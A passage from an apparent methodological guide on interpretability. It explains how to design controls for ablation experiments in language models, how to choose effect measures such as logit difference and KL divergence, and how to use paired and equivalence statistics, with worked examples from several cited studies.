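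Ablating the components that seem least important is a weak control. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern such as ABA, made from random tokens, and asked it to complete a third. They scored every attention head by patching, then ablated heads starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they instead ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers as a control, they had to remove almost all of the heads before the probability fell that far. This shows that the scores separate important heads from unimportant ones, but not that the high-scoring heads matter more than *typical* heads, because the control heads were the ones with the least effect in patching.

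A random control can also help test whether a circuit needs a single connection. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, add a random path to a circuit, remove one of the new connections and measure the change. This estimates the effect of removing a connection that the circuit doesn't need. If removing an original connection has no larger effect, they count it as unnecessary. For two published circuits, they could remove 20% of the connections with little effect.

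### Another task's components

A random set can't reveal whether a component serves every task. Li and Subramani therefore also ablate the circuits they found for the other five tasks:

specificity gap = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on task A without another task's circuit

A repeat of the study used individual MLP neurons instead of whole attention heads and MLPs. The table shows averages over the five models and six tasks. The two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, both use gradients to approximate patching.

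| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Necessity: zeros / means | Specificity gap in points: zeros / means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

When circuits were made up of whole heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit did hardly more harm than removing another task's. This was expected for the Gemma models under EAP-IG, because two tasks' circuits shared on average more than 80% of their combined components. In the Llama and Qwen models, the average overlap was below 50%, but the gap in harm was still at most 2.7 points. The average gap of 5.4 points for RelP comes from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each. The gap was close to zero in the other three models.

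In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. These shared components probably do general work that any task requires.

The model may still need the circuit even if the gap is small, because a component that is necessary for every task is also necessary for addition. The gap matters when someone wants to explain how the model adds, or to remove one ability without harming others.

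Addition was also a partial exception to the pattern. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in the circuit for addition but not in the circuit for the other task, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits were much more specific, but a task's circuit included only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example, compared with 78 to 89% of the heads and MLPs that mattered. In indirect object identification, removing the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

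A further test on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 autoencoder features shared by most prompts in this task also left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. Testing only the common features would have wrongly suggested that the model hardly depends on its features.

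The heads that Yang and colleagues identified would also need to be tested on other tasks. Their scores for one group of heads correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with a measure of how much each head helps to represent the task that the prompt's examples illustrate. Ablating that group might therefore impair performance on many tasks that a model learns from examples, not just completing ABA patterns.

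### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research produces similar results. It cites earlier studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches all gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its own first example, a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

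The proposed remedy begins with running the same analysis on B random versions of the network. If T is the score that measures how well the explanation fits, then

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The same formula applies to random sets of components, so a single random set, like the one Garcia used for each number of deleted layers, can't give a p-value below 0.5.

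Twenty random draws are enough for a single test at the 5% level, but running many tests requires more. If a tester examines all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small at that level, about seven will seem important by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues use for connections, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the threshold becomes 0.05/144 ≈ 0.00035, which requires at least 2,879 random draws to reach.

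*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained models with 100 random versions on three probing tasks. For sentiment, every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

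The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the states of Pythia-160M. The random versions of the model kept the trained word vectors, from which a probe could already explain about 45% of the variation. After the random layers, the probe explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was statistically very clear. Someone comparing the probe only with random guessing would have attributed to the layers all the information that was already in the word vectors.

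An untrained network is harder to use as a control when testing necessity, because it has no accuracy for an ablation to reduce. It is more useful when a method searches for a component or direction, because the tester can run the same search on a random network and see how good the result is. Makelov and colleagues did this and found an effective patching direction in an MLP with random weights. The tester can also randomize the weights of a single block, shuffle the labels or randomly rotate the hidden states. These controls take far less compute than retraining, and each tests something slightly different.

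The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a low bar. The more serious problem it raises is that several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. Model B, which can double the 7 or recall the memorised 14, is a simple example. A circuit with only the doubling route gives the right answer, and so does one with only the memorised route, so checking only whether a circuit reproduces the answer can't distinguish them. Replacing the 7 with a 9 does, because B then answers 18.

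Under the full proposal, researchers should therefore state which causal questions an explanation needs to answer, which explanations they considered, and how they measured error. They should also report how uncertain the result is and, if several explanations fit, present all of them. Researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers could see which questions they chose.

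### Choosing the measure

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model also solves mazes, marking a path from start to goal on a 30 by 30 grid. On this task, the size of an effect depends heavily on the metric. Rodrigues and Kang set one of the model's two states to zero at every step and measured the change in percentage points.

| Measure | High-level state zeroed | Low-level state zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| All cells correct | −0.8 | −0.4 |
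| Path cells correct | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Path connects start and goal | −26.0 | −7.0 |
| Path is valid | −32.5 | −8.5 |

Most of the 900 cells are walls and open floor that the model only has to copy. A loss of 0.8 points is about seven cells per maze, and one missing cell can break a path. Someone who looked only at the accuracy per cell would conclude that the model hardly needs its high-level state.

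Zeroing the low-level state at a single step lowered the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points, but swapping in the state from another maze lowered it by 43 to 56 points from step 4 on. Rodrigues and Kang infer that the low-level state carries the path while the model is working it out. The swap shows that the model uses the state. But zeroing did so little harm that most of the damage from the swap must come from spoofing, where the swapped state misleads the model, and the model depends little on the state at any one step.

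When the answer is a single choice, the common measures are accuracy, flip rate, logit difference and KL divergence. The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right answer and a chosen rival, so it ignores all other answers, which KL divergence includes. The measures can therefore rank two ablations in opposite orders:

| | Right answer | Main rival | All others | Logit difference | KL divergence |
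|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Ablation 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.126 |
| Ablation 2 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.058 |

The first ablation lowers the probabilities of both leading answers in the same proportion, so the logit difference between them does not change. The second ablation changes the answer, even though its KL divergence is less than half that of the first.

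The right answer's logit can also mislead on its own, because the prediction depends on the logits of competing answers too. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, studied a small protein model that predicts a hidden amino acid. When the first position is hidden, the model nearly always predicts methionine, which begins most proteins. When they followed the hidden position with a growing chain of alanines, methionine's logit stayed about the same, but alanine's rose and overtook it after nine or ten alanines. They therefore mainly measure methionine's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. In another test, they removed position information at the hidden position in one layer at a time. Methionine's logit fell, but methionine remained the top prediction, so accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

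Accuracy on the complete answer, together with the flip rate, is the best measure for testing a claim that the model needs a state to answer. Logit differences are better for detecting a partial contribution, if the tester has chosen the right competing answer. KL divergence is most useful when it is tiny. By Pinsker's inequality, no answer's probability can have changed by more than √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.001 on an item rules out any change above about 2.2 percentage points.

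### When accuracy does not change

Suppose a tester ablates a state and runs 300 test items. Six right answers become wrong and six wrong answers become right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but 12 answers (4%) have switched between right and wrong, so the ablation did affect the model.

The result is also compatible with a real change in accuracy of two percentage points in either direction. Each item counts as −1 if it became wrong, +1 if it became right and 0 otherwise. The average is 0 and the variance is 12/300 = 0.04, so the standard deviation is 0.2. The standard error of the average is 0.2/√300 ≈ 0.0115, and the 95% interval is ±1.96 × 0.0115, or about ±2.3 percentage points. If many items are variants of the same few templates, they aren't independent and the true interval is wider.

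This calculation is *paired* because it compares each item's results across the two runs. If the tester had treated the runs as separate samples, each with an accuracy of 80%, the interval would have been about ±6.4 points, nearly three times as wide, because it would have included the differences in difficulty between items.

McNemar's test is a paired test that uses only the items whose correctness changed. If the ablation has no net effect, each of these items is equally likely to have changed in either direction. If six became wrong and six became right, there is no evidence of a net effect. If ten became wrong and two became right, the p-value would be 0.039, so a fall in accuracy of only 2.7 points would be statistically significant.

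To show that an intervention had no meaningful effect, the tester has to choose an equivalence margin in advance, because a non-significant result isn't enough. The margin is the largest change that would count as negligible, and the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie within it. The 300 items are enough for a margin of three points, but a margin of one point would require about 1,540 items at the same 4% rate of change. (The usual equivalence test, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, uses the 90% interval, here ±1.9 points.) The margin should be small compared with the benefit claimed for the state. If latent reasoning tokens supposedly add two points of accuracy, a test with a three-point margin can't show that they add nothing.

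Rodrigues and Kang treat a non-significant difference between removing top-ranked and random features as equivalence. Their data support equivalence to within one point in at least one case. In a version of the network trained the usual way, removing the top features lowered the score by 1.59 points and removing random ones lowered it by 1.37 (paired p = 0.39, 200 puzzles). These figures imply a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.7 to +0.3 points.

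Shi and colleagues test whether a circuit is equivalent to the full model, with equivalence as the null hypothesis. The test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, and rejects equivalence only if there is strong evidence that this share differs from one half by more than a set tolerance. With few examples, a poor circuit can pass. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the circuit does worse than the model on eight of ten examples. A circuit that did worse 60% of the time, which the tolerance allows, would do at least that badly in 17% of samples of ten, so the test wouldn't reject equivalence. It would if the circuit did worse on 80 of 100 examples. All four circuits from trained language models failed the test. These failures are informative, but a pass would mean little unless there were enough examples to detect a poor circuit.
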